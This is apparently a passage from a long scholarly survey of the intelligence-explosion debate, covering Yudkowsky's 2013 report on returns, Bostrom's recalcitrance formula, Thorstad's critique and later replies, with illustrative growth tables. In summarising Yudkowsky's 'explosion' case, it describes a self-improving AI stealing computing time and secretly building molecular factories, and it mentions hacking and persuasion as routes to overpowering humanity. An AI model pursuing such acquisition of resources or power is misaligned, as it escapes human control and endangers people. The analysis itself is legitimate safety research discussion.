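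But the list of processes grows, because researchers discover that one process is really two, or come across a new one while studying another. In the chapter's equation, the number of processes multiplies by 2φ every *T* years, where φ is the share of processes that give rise to a new one. That factor is right only if the processes that don't give rise to a new one drop out. If they stay, it should be 1 + φ, which is larger. In one example φ is 0.6 and *T* is five years, so the factor is 1.2 and one process becomes 38 within a century. The shortfall in each process shrinks by about 4% a year, but every new process starts with a shortfall of 1, and *D* keeps rising. Plebe and Perconti also tried more favorable assumptions, under which later processes matter less and split less often. *D* then stays around 1 for the whole century.

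Plebe and Perconti's main evidence was the history of computer vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported how cells in the brain's first visual area respond to what an animal sees, and machine vision as good as a person's seemed within reach. Researchers then found that this area does only a small, simple part of visual processing, and separate fields formed to study motion, colour, attention and faces. Plebe and Perconti saw a similar pattern in language. A small neural network with a vocabulary of a few words learned some grammar in 1990, and they thought no model in the next twenty years had matched it.

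The equation doesn't show that machines improve more slowly, though. A machine's total ability is the number of processes minus *D*, and in the first example this rises throughout, from zero to roughly half of the 38 processes. *D* goes up because researchers keep learning how much intelligence involves. Plebe and Perconti admitted that *D* was not an absolute measure, and that nobody could list all the processes in advance. Large neural networks have since weakened their argument too, by handling many of these processes at once without a separate research programme for each.

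### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky read the hypothesis as a claim about diminishing returns. If returns did diminish, he argued, evolution should have slowed almost to a stop. But it took more than 500 million years to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and only about four million more to get to humans. Human brains then stayed much the same while technology kept improving. To prevent an explosion, all these trends would have to turn down sharply just past the human level, when machines began to design machines.

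Yudkowsky's reply only partly applies to Plebe and Perconti, because their equation depends only on time and they had not drawn a curve of effort against intelligence. But he was right that the equation leaves out the feedback loop, since it has research going on at the same rate however intelligent the machines become. Plebe and Perconti had set the loop aside because they knew of no artificial system that could design a new algorithm. Google's AlphaEvolve has since done so, finding a faster routine for training Gemini.

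Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had a realistic model also applied to his own side. In 2010, Sandberg had surveyed mathematical models of a singularity and found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Yudkowsky quoted this at the start of his report and called the missing analysis an open problem, the term mathematicians use for a question they can state but not yet answer.

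### The chain reaction

An agent reinvests its intelligence when it puts more computing power, higher speed or better algorithms into mental work that may produce a larger, faster or better-designed mind. Yudkowsky called the subject microeconomics because that field studies how rational agents, such as firms, seek the best return. He distinguished it from a general economic speed-up, such as the one Hanson had already modelled. In Hanson's model, computers run copies of human minds and the economy doubles within months, but none of those minds is smarter than a person or can design one that is.

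Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. While *k* was below 1, the radiation rose a little each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, and then levelled off. At *k* = 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

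Timing mattered as much as *k*. About 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of the fragments of split atoms. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as quickly as the late neutrons appeared. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. An AI that needs a new chip factory for each improvement resembles Fermi's reactor, while one that can improve by rewriting its code resembles the faster version. Yudkowsky didn't mean the comparison as an argument, and he noted that a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle, unlike uranium, which doesn't try to push the rod back out.

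The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Yudkowsky's. Suppose researchers improve a machine by 100 units, and each unit of improvement leads to *k* more units in the next round. If *k* is 0.9, the rounds add 100, 90, 81 and so on, and the total never passes 1,000. If *k* is 1.1, each round adds more than the last, and the fiftieth round after the first adds about 11,700 by itself. The gain can still be large when *k* is below 1. The total is then 100/(1 − *k*), which is ten times the researchers' own contribution when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99.

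Yudkowsky described three cases:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each equal gain takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. AI isn't worth its cost, and life goes on much as before.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI joins an economy that already grows exponentially and gradually makes it grow faster. People have some time to react.
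- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short rounds).** One AI rewrites its code and buys or steals computing time. It then learns to predict the structures of proteins, orders custom ones from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved one step of the third story, the prediction of protein structures, and no molecular factories have followed. A superintelligence might get further with the same knowledge, but going from predicted structures to a factory evidently takes more work than the story suggests.

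### How the curve depends on the returns

A fixed *k* assumes that returns stay the same as the machine improves. The equation d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵖ, another illustration that isn't in the report, allows returns to change. *I* is intelligence, *c* sets the overall speed, and *p* measures how strongly intelligence adds to its own growth. If *p* is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and *I* reaches infinity at a definite date. The table starts from *I* = 1, with *c* = 0.1.

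| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 100 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

In the last column *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which diverges at *t* = 10. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some physical limit must make the equation fail before then. In the first row, the three curves differ by only a few percent. Nobody can measure intelligence that finely, so early on a forecaster could hardly tell which curve the world was following.

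The report contains one calculation of this kind. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers run on those computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that 4.5, so the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. The equation is *y*′ = *eʸ*, where *y* is the time that has passed for the researchers and *eʸ* is how fast they think. Their speed then follows the same kind of curve as *p* = 2. Yudkowsky had asked people about this scenario since he was seventeen, but by 2013 he no longer thought it important, because he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He kept it as a simple example of what happens when a process starts to speed up its own causes.

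### What evolution shows about returns

Yudkowsky relied most on human evolution. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million, so progress didn't slow. He admitted that named fossils don't mark equal steps in ability, but thought that brain sizes and tools also showed steady or slightly accelerating progress. He also argued that if returns had been falling steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, yet only humans build rockets. He contrasted this with poison, which millions of species have without any being far ahead of the rest.

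Time is a poor measure of effort, however. Once hominids depended on intelligence to survive, natural selection may have acted more strongly on their brains, so a shorter period could contain more selection. Yudkowsky answered with a result from genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers an advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. Among 100,000 individuals, a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and needs about 770 generations, while a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and needs about 7,700. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, the brain would almost have stopped evolving. This is a good argument about reproductive advantage but a weaker one about intelligence because, as Yudkowsky conceded, being slightly cleverer can bring a large number of children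 if everyone wants the cleverest mate.

Yudkowsky's most original argument was about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, evolution would have favoured a smaller brain and used the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient, because each unit of light costs less. The argument doesn't show how much more valuable the extra tissue became. It also doesn't hold for more recent evolution, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepted that the benefit of further brain growth might have levelled off.

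A more serious objection is that the gap between chimpanzees and people may come mostly from crossing a single threshold, language, which let hominids build up knowledge over generations. A species can cross it only once. Yudkowsky replied that people might be barely past this threshold, because they still can't copy a skill from one brain to another, as machines could. He acknowledged that growth records alone can hardly settle this. The fossil evidence does make it unlikely that evolution faced a steep barrier between chimpanzee and human intelligence, but it can't show whether there is one above the human level.

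### Chess programs and computer chips

Chess provides evidence for both sides. Each doubling of a program's computing power adds roughly the same number of points to its rating, so equal gains take exponentially more hardware. Better algorithms raised ratings much more. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of that speed. A player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95% of the available points in a match.

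The comparison makes the algorithms look better than they are, because its count of operations leaves out the special chess chips that did much of Deep Blue's searching. People also wrote both programs, so the improvement shows what human programmers can do with a narrow problem. The return that matters here is how much a better chess program would help to write the next one, which the comparison doesn't measure. A rating is also only one possible scale, so "equal gains" has the same weakness as the scales that Hutter examined.

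Moore's law seems to offer stronger support for an intelligence explosion. Intel's spending on each generation of chips grew exponentially, but computing power doubled faster than the spending did. Some of this improvement came from knowledge that earlier researchers and other companies had built up, which one firm's budget doesn't measure. Computing may also be an exception, since batteries and power stations haven't improved at a comparable rate.

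Yudkowsky used Moore's law mainly to argue about method. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because engineers produce the trend, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if such a mind still took 18 months to double the speed of a chip.

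He compared this to a lesson that the economist Robert Lucas drew in the 1970s. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, but when the American central bank tried to exploit the pattern, people came to expect inflation and the pattern changed. Lucas concluded that forecasting under new conditions requires a model of the causes. Hanson instead took the "outside view", relying on the record of similar cases rather than a theory of the details. Extrapolating from earlier jumps in economic growth, he expected the next to cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

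Both approaches have a weakness. The outside view depends on choosing the right comparison, and Kurzweil and Hanson had chosen different ones. Yudkowsky's approach needs quantities such as "the difficulty of improving a chip", which nobody observes directly, and a forecaster can adjust them until they give the desired answer. Commenting on a draft, Hanson pointed out that people can leave something out of a formal model without thinking it negligible.

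### Human science

The history of science bears most directly on the question because it shows intelligent beings working on hard problems. It seems to show diminishing returns. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If that impression is right, exponentially more research produced roughly constant progress.

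Yudkowsky blamed the way people organise research. Scientists have to pass on ideas through speech and writing, train for years and work within bureaucracies. He also suggested a "hero theory", that any organisation has room for only a few people who feel allowed to do something important, but he said that its mechanism wasn't very plausible and that the sociology of science was not his field. He argued that an AI that spread to more hardware would have none of these problems, so its returns could be much higher.

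The alternative explanation is that easy discoveries come first and later ones are harder. Yudkowsky listed this as the most charitable explanation, but it also damages his case the most, because harder problems would slow machines down too. One reader thought it was the most likely explanation and cited places like the CERN physics laboratory, where thousands of people work for decades on results that no small team could reach. Yudkowsky had no measurements to decide between the two explanations. His belief in high returns therefore rests more on evidence from evolution than on evidence from research, although a self-improving AI would be doing research.

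### Curves that history could refute

Yudkowsky didn't think that one of these records was the right model for AI. All of them are true at once, so a good theory should explain why chess ratings, brains and chips followed different curves. He proposed three steps:

1. Write each position as a set of return curves, which state how much output a given investment yields. Say which past observations would refute them.
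2. Put all the positions into a common format, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcome.
3. Build a wide range of possible models, give more weight to the simpler ones, discard or downgrade those that fit history badly, and see what the rest predict.

The fizzle shows how the first step might work. If every equal gain in intelligence needed ten times the hardware, two such gains between *Australopithecus* and modern humans would have needed a brain a hundred times as large. The brain grew only about fourfold, which refutes that version. A defender can answer that most of the gain came from better algorithms, as Yudkowsky himself believed. But then the defender needs a second curve for algorithms, and a reason why evolution got large returns from improving them but engineers will get small ones. The method makes people state such assumptions. It can't stop them from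 adding more to save a position, and with so few past cases, many sets of curves would fit the evidence.

Yudkowsky expected the third step to yield a few yes-or-no answers but no dates. He most wanted to know how steep the curve is near the human level, whether early growth would be smooth, and whether a machine well below that level could start an explosion. Good had assumed a machine better than every human at everything. Yudkowsky thought an explosion required far less, since evolution had produced people without having any intelligence itself. He also wanted to know whether one project could get far ahead of the others. With high enough returns, a seven-day lead might become permanent, while with low returns competitors would catch up.

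Yudkowsky thought the whole programme would take at least a doctoral thesis, and he didn't take even the first step for his own position. "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" argues for an explosion informally, and he wrote that if a model looked trustworthy but predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it. He also predicted that a self-improving system would either stall without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range in between. AI companies in 2026 seem to be in that range, where their models speed up research noticeably but people still do part of the work.

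### How readers received the report

The Institute published the report itself, without journal peer review, though Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman were among those who commented on drafts. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* directed readers to LessWrong for public discussion and to a private mailing list for technical work. In *New report*, Yudkowsky described the 40,000-word report as a more compact successor to his earlier online debate with Hanson. The long discussion below *New report* served as a kind of open review.

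Readers caught errors in the first version. It described the fizzle with the sum log(*w*) + log(log(*w*)) + …, where *w* is the amount of mental work invested, and said that the sum settled down quickly. Readers pointed out that it soon requires the logarithm of a negative number. For *w* = 1,000, the fifth term doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replaced the formula, but one reader had noticed a deeper problem. If the machine keeps adding its returns to what it has already invested, the total keeps rising slightly faster than a straight line, even with logarithmic returns. The fizzle is therefore better described as steady progress with no acceleration, and Yudkowsky said much the same in his reply.

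Several readers asked what the units were. The report refers to "optimization power" and to linear or exponential gains in intelligence, but doesn't explain how to measure either. Under the fizzle formula, the percentage returned depends on the unit chosen, so it can't be used to determine whether *k* is above 1. An investment of 1,000 units returns about 6.9, or 0.7%. If the same work is counted in units a thousand times smaller, the investment is a million units and the return is 13.8, or 0.0014%. Yudkowsky's plan to use observable quantities, such as chip speeds, avoids this problem, but somebody then has to connect those quantities to intelligence.

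Other objections concerned bottlenecks. One reader noted that even if computers designed every chip, Intel would still have to build the factories, which cost more with each generation. Yudkowsky had argued that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that tired researchers hold them back more than slow equipment does. His claim was anecdotal, as were the replies from readers who had worked in laboratories. They said that their experiments or programs ran all night, though one still thought that researchers caused most of the delay and that programs held up the work for only about a week each month.

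A long argument about computational complexity settled little. A reader wanted the report to discuss which problems no computer can solve quickly, and mentioned protein folding. Yudkowsky answered that nothing that has physically happened, including the folding of proteins in cells, can have required solving such a problem. Others replied that small or easy cases of hard problems are often solved, and he conceded the point. As with McDermott's theorem, we can infer little from the worst case about the cases that matter. But the objection retains some force for protein design, because designing a protein for a new purpose may be much harder than predicting how an existing one folds.

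Readers also thought the report unfit for an academic journal because it opened with a note on how Good had anglicised his name, told stories about Kurzweil and read in places like a blog post. One reader estimated that a competent technical writer could turn it into a paper or two within a week. The revised version of September 2013 moved the note about Good's name to a footnote but kept the stories and the informal style. It also added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' forum when he beat a team of thousands in an online game, a fact that weakened the report's evidence that human groups think inefficiently.

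Yudkowsky had hoped that economists would take up the problem, but the first follow-up came from Katja Grace, who had helped with the research for the report. Her *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, published in August 2013, examined how algorithms had improved in several fields. Such records extend the comparison of chess programs to other problems and show how quickly human researchers find better methods. A return curve also requires knowing how much that pace would change if the researchers became more intelligent, which the records don't show.

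## Did philosophers take up the papers after 2013?

Philosophers who discussed the intelligence explosion after 2013 mostly wrote about Chalmers's article or Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They rarely argued with the Institute's survey chapters or Yudkowsky's report on returns. The most thorough philosophical critique of the idea is David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad asked nearly the same question as Yudkowsky, whether gains in intelligence can keep producing further gains, and concluded that nobody had given good reasons to expect this.

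### Reviews of the volume

The journal *Minds and Machines* published a four-page review of *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2014. The reviewer, Akop Nazaretyan, worked at the Russian Academy of Sciences on "mega-history", which treats the history of nature and of humanity as one process. His review cites two works, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and his own book on global forecasting. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) used the argument from acceleration rather than Good's. He relied on calculations that extend an accelerating series of turning points in evolution and human history and place a decisive one near the middle of this century.

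Harold Linstone, the editor of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, drafted a review of the book for his journal, and Eden and colleagues posted excerpts on the book's blog. Linstone found the sceptical chapters in Part IV the most provocative. He complained only that the book neglected some of the sharpest writing on the subject, including an article by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on how many singularities are near.

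The other notices are mostly endorsements. Springer's page for the book quotes a favorable paragraph by David Wood, chair of the London Futurists, who saw in the volume the coming birth of a rigorous field of "singularity studies". His full text, which is on the blog, also says that "the field is not yet born" and that the contributors often talked past each other, but Springer replaced those sentences with ellipses. Ted Goertzel, a sociologist and the father of one of the contributors, gave the book five stars on Amazon. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, recommended it in 2016 but found the arguments on both sides "less interesting" than the fact that so many serious people cared about the topic.

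Two reviews were more useful. In July 2013, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski hoped the volume would be a first step towards "empirically-driven models" of whether a singularity is plausible. Yudkowsky was asking for much the same thing that year. A month later, the blogger at Bayesian Investor judged the papers to be "of widely varying quality" and compared several to cautious versions of LessWrong posts.

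### Who cited the survey chapter

Citation counts are a rough measure of later uptake. Chalmers's 2010 article had 427 citations in the database SciVal by August 2026, according to the Australian National University's research portal. In September 2025, PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed seven works that cite Muehlhauser and Salamon. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SciVal covers journals in every field, while PhilArchive concentrates on philosophy and surely misses some citations, since it relies partly on users to add them by hand. The real gap is therefore smaller than 427 to 7, though probably still large.

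Two of the seven works came from the authors' own circle. Sotala, who had co-written the Institute's 2013 survey of proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, asked in 2017 how easily AI could become superhuman. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between rival AI teams in 2016. The other five were by outsiders:

- John Danaher (2015) compared Bostrom's defence of AI risk to sceptical theism, the view that people can't judge whether God has good reasons for allowing evil.
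- Ivana Damnjanović (2015), in the *Bulletin of Science, Technology and Society*, wrote about AI and democracy in the novels of Neal Asher.

- Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022) argued in a book that machines as intelligent as people are mathematically impossible.
- Christian Hugo Hoffmann called for more modesty and clearer concepts in AI.
- Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024) reviewed arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

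So some philosophers outside the circle knew of the chapter. But a citation shows only that they listed it, and an index of philosophy can't show whether economists or computer scientists used it.

For the volume as a whole, Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, reported 84 publications that cited it, the latest from May 2024. That is about four for each of the 20 chapters, though a count for the whole book may miss works that cite a single chapter. Altmetric also reported that 82 people had saved the book in the reference manager Mendeley. At least 45 were students, 18 worked in computer science and five in philosophy.

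Philosophers were also a minority among the people writing on these subjects. *Intelligence Unbound* (2014) was a collection on machine minds and on uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to a computer. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, only ten of its 29 contributors gave an academic affiliation in philosophy, and two of those were students. The share is close to that in the 2012 symposium on Chalmers, and several names recur, among them Chalmers, Hanson, Sandberg, Loosemore and Ben Goertzel. Most of the chapters concerned uploading. The reviewer guessed that superhuman AI was such an old topic that little of general interest remained to be said about it. That guess is odd, because the topic's central premise had hardly been examined.

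Much the same group wrote for a 2014 journal issue on the risks of general AI, edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller. PhilArchive lists Omohundro, Sotala, Sandberg, Yampolskiy and both Goertzels among the authors. In 2016 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked in the title of a *Prospect* essay where the philosophical scrutiny of AI was. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites the essay.

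### Bostrom's book replaces the surveys

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter to readers who were waiting for Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. Once the book came out, readers no longer needed the chapter as a substitute. The book covered the routes to AI, the speed of an explosion, the goals of machines and the problem of controlling them, which different authors had covered in separate papers.

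Critics responded to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Danaher's abstract calls it the "apotheosis" of academic work on AI risk. Goertzel (2015), who had co-written a survey chapter himself, answered Bostrom at length. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) also criticizes the book. It separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes using tools. If much of what people can do comes from techne, a machine with a better mind won't automatically be better at everything.

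Bostrom also gave critics a formula to attack:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence requires, so low recalcitrance means high returns. In Bostrom's main example, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

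Those numbers follow from three assumptions. People's effort stays constant and would by itself double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. The machine's own effort is proportional to its intelligence *I* and initially equals the people's. Recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. The first column of results below uses all three assumptions. The other two columns start at the same speed but change the third.

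| Months | Recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises with *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 17 | 25 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 18 | infinite | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 60 | no value | 19 | 4.3 |

The result therefore depends on recalcitrance. In each case the machine contributes the same effort at a given level, but the result after 18 months ranges from about a doubling to infinity.

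### Thorstad's five doubts

Many earlier critics had denied that general intelligence is a clear concept, or that machines would soon reach the human level. Thorstad accepted both claims for the sake of argument and questioned only whether machine intelligence would grow as the hypothesis predicts. He took the form of the hypothesis from Eden and colleagues, in which some quantity grows at an accelerating rate and the result is a break in human history. The quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, and the growth has to last until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

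Thorstad argued that the claim of such growth is implausible at the outset and so needs very strong evidence. Rapid growth often fades. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population data that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

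How extraordinary the claim is depends on how fast the explosion is supposed to be. Thorstad noted that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, which he thought too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. But Chalmers required only that superintelligence follow within decades, and Loosemore and Goertzel would have accepted a century. Thorstad cited their chapter for its target of 100 to 1,000 times the human level but didn't mention how long they allowed for reaching it.

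Thorstad argued that good ideas become harder to find, and compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Economists have found this pattern in many fields, including chip design. He argued that the difficulty comes from the problem being studied and would therefore affect machine researchers too. This is a good reply to the survey chapters' list of machine advantages, because speed and copying increase the supply of research without making the remaining discoveries easier. He did allow that human research slows partly because each generation has more to learn, and that machines would cope with that much better. Yudkowsky had blamed human science's slow progress on limits of this kind.

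Harder problems alone don't rule out an explosion, however. Suppose the first doubling of a machine's intelligence takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the research it can do. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and ten doublings take less than four years. If every doubling needs three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 113 years. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if it gets harder faster than the researchers improve, and Thorstad's fishing analogy can't establish whether it does.

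If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest is a bottleneck that can't, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. Thorstad applied this to algorithms and then to hardware, which needs mines, factories and power stations. In his summary he wrote that one bottleneck would halt an explosion, but his argument shows only that it would slow one, and a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be a very large change.

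Chips can take only so much energy before they overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad concluded that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits like these. That is certainly true, but it matters only if the limits are close to the human level, and he did not estimate where they are.

Thorstad argued that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cited a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. He added that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

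This is the most original of the five, but it faces the problem of scales that Hutter had raised. In the Elo system used for chess, a lead of 400 rating points means a player should score ten times as much as the opponent, and a lead of 800 means a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a better measure. That is fair, but without an agreed measure, his claim that growth is linear is no more secure than their claim that it is exponential.

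### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers was disappointed in 2012 that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligent designers are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad later did, and pointed out that Chalmers's only evidence for it was a single comparison, between Turing and an average person. This is also the most favourable case, because in the first years of computing the easy discoveries were still available.

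Thorstad also thought the example confused intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could reply that his argument works for any capacity, including design ability itself. But then the example fails, both because Turing's machines couldn't design anything and because Turing's own design ability was far above average. This objection succeeds and leaves the proportionality thesis without evidence, though it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

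Thorstad sorted Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. One group describes plausible improvements that may have only limited effects. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation, give a machine the whole Library of Congress to read, or buy more hardware. Thorstad noted that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped people only to a limited extent. Another group, which includes the possibility that a single clever insight will produce superintelligence, restates the hope without supporting it.

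The last group is Bostrom's appeal to history, which supports the first column of the table. Bostrom supposed that machines had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad answered that transistor counts don't measure intelligence and that the effort had not been constant, since keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. With these corrections, the record points to rising recalcitrance, which supports the last column. This is Thorstad's strongest criticism because it uses Bostrom's own evidence against him. It applies best to chips, but Bostrom had also counted software, where the record is different and harder to measure.

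Thorstad did not argue with the Institute's papers in the same way. He did not cite Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. He cited Yudkowsky's 2013 report twice, once as an example of the Institute's research and once as a source of the argument that AI could destroy humanity, but did not discuss its evidence on returns. That evidence includes human evolution, in which brains kept growing as they improved. This is the kind of long-term record that Thorstad said Chalmers lacked. He could have objected that the evolution of brains is a poor guide to engineering.

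The paper's conclusion became milder between versions. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), and "undersupported" in the published abstract. "Undersupported" fits the arguments better. But Thorstad also wrote in the published text that the hypothesis's falsity "should be uncontroversial", which a lack of support cannot establish.

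### Replies and later work

Several works from 2025 and 2026 discuss the idea briefly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether actual AI research is heading toward the singularity at all. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of long-range predictions, cites the philosopher Margaret Boden, who devoted most of the last chapter of her 2018 introduction to AI to obstacles that believers in the singularity had misunderstood. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews the debate, naming Chalmers as the influential defender and Thorstad as one of the sceptics.

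Technical papers have used the philosophers too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a definite date, is a strong assumption, and adds that growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-curve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces recursive self-improvement to Good and to Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007. It examines what a system must be able to do for its improvements to build on each other, and leaves aside whether an explosion is coming.

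Kirk-Giannini, one of the philosophers who had cited Muehlhauser and Salamon, joined Tom Davidson of Forethought in writing the most direct reply to Thorstad. They announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. In their abstract, the hypothesis is that a period of rapid progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research, while Thorstad's definition requires machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

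If AI research sped up tenfold for a few years and then slowed, Thorstad would be right that no singularity had occurred, but people would have had very little time to test the machines built in those years. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another philosophical assessment, similarly states in its abstract that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do quickly enough to affect safety.

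Thorstad had partly anticipated this move. He wrote that anyone who drops the claim of an intelligence explosion has to show how less powerful machines, arriving more slowly, could overcome humanity while rival projects and governments had time to react. He thought no one had shown that abilities such as hacking, persuasion and access to weapons would be enough, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. Most of his objections about growth therefore do not apply to the weak version, but its defenders need a separate argument for catastrophe.

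The main dispute in the forum comments was whether copies of a researcher would contribute as much as new hires. The draft assumed that doubling the effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. One reader objected that each new hire brings new ideas, training and experience, while identical copies don't. The reply used the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, while a company that hires ever more people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed that the first few copies would help in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company of Avas would share her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". A reader of Muehlhauser's draft had made the same point.

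Whether progress accelerates could depend on how useful copies are compared with new researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. If copies are as good as new researchers, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. If four times the computing power gives only twice the effective research, *r* has to be above 2. A value of 1.5 would mean acceleration in the first case and a slowdown in the second.

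The same reader found that the draft had misquoted the 90% range for one of its estimates of *r*, giving the lower end as 0.082 instead of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini accepted the correction. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, still includes values below and above 1, so it is compatible with progress that either fades or speeds up.

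## Did economists take up the question of returns, and what have they found?

The ratio *r* comes from growth economics, and the equation behind it dates from 1995. Three economists who wrote about the intelligence explosion in 2013 did not use it. James Miller worked out how investors would treat a company that might start one, Robin Hanson objected to Miller's assumptions, and Bryan Caplan dismissed the idea in a blog post. Yudkowsky had wanted economists to state return curves and test them against history, but none of the three tried. Growth economists began to model AI research a few years later, and by 2026 several researchers had estimated the returns.

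### Miller on the incentives of an AI company

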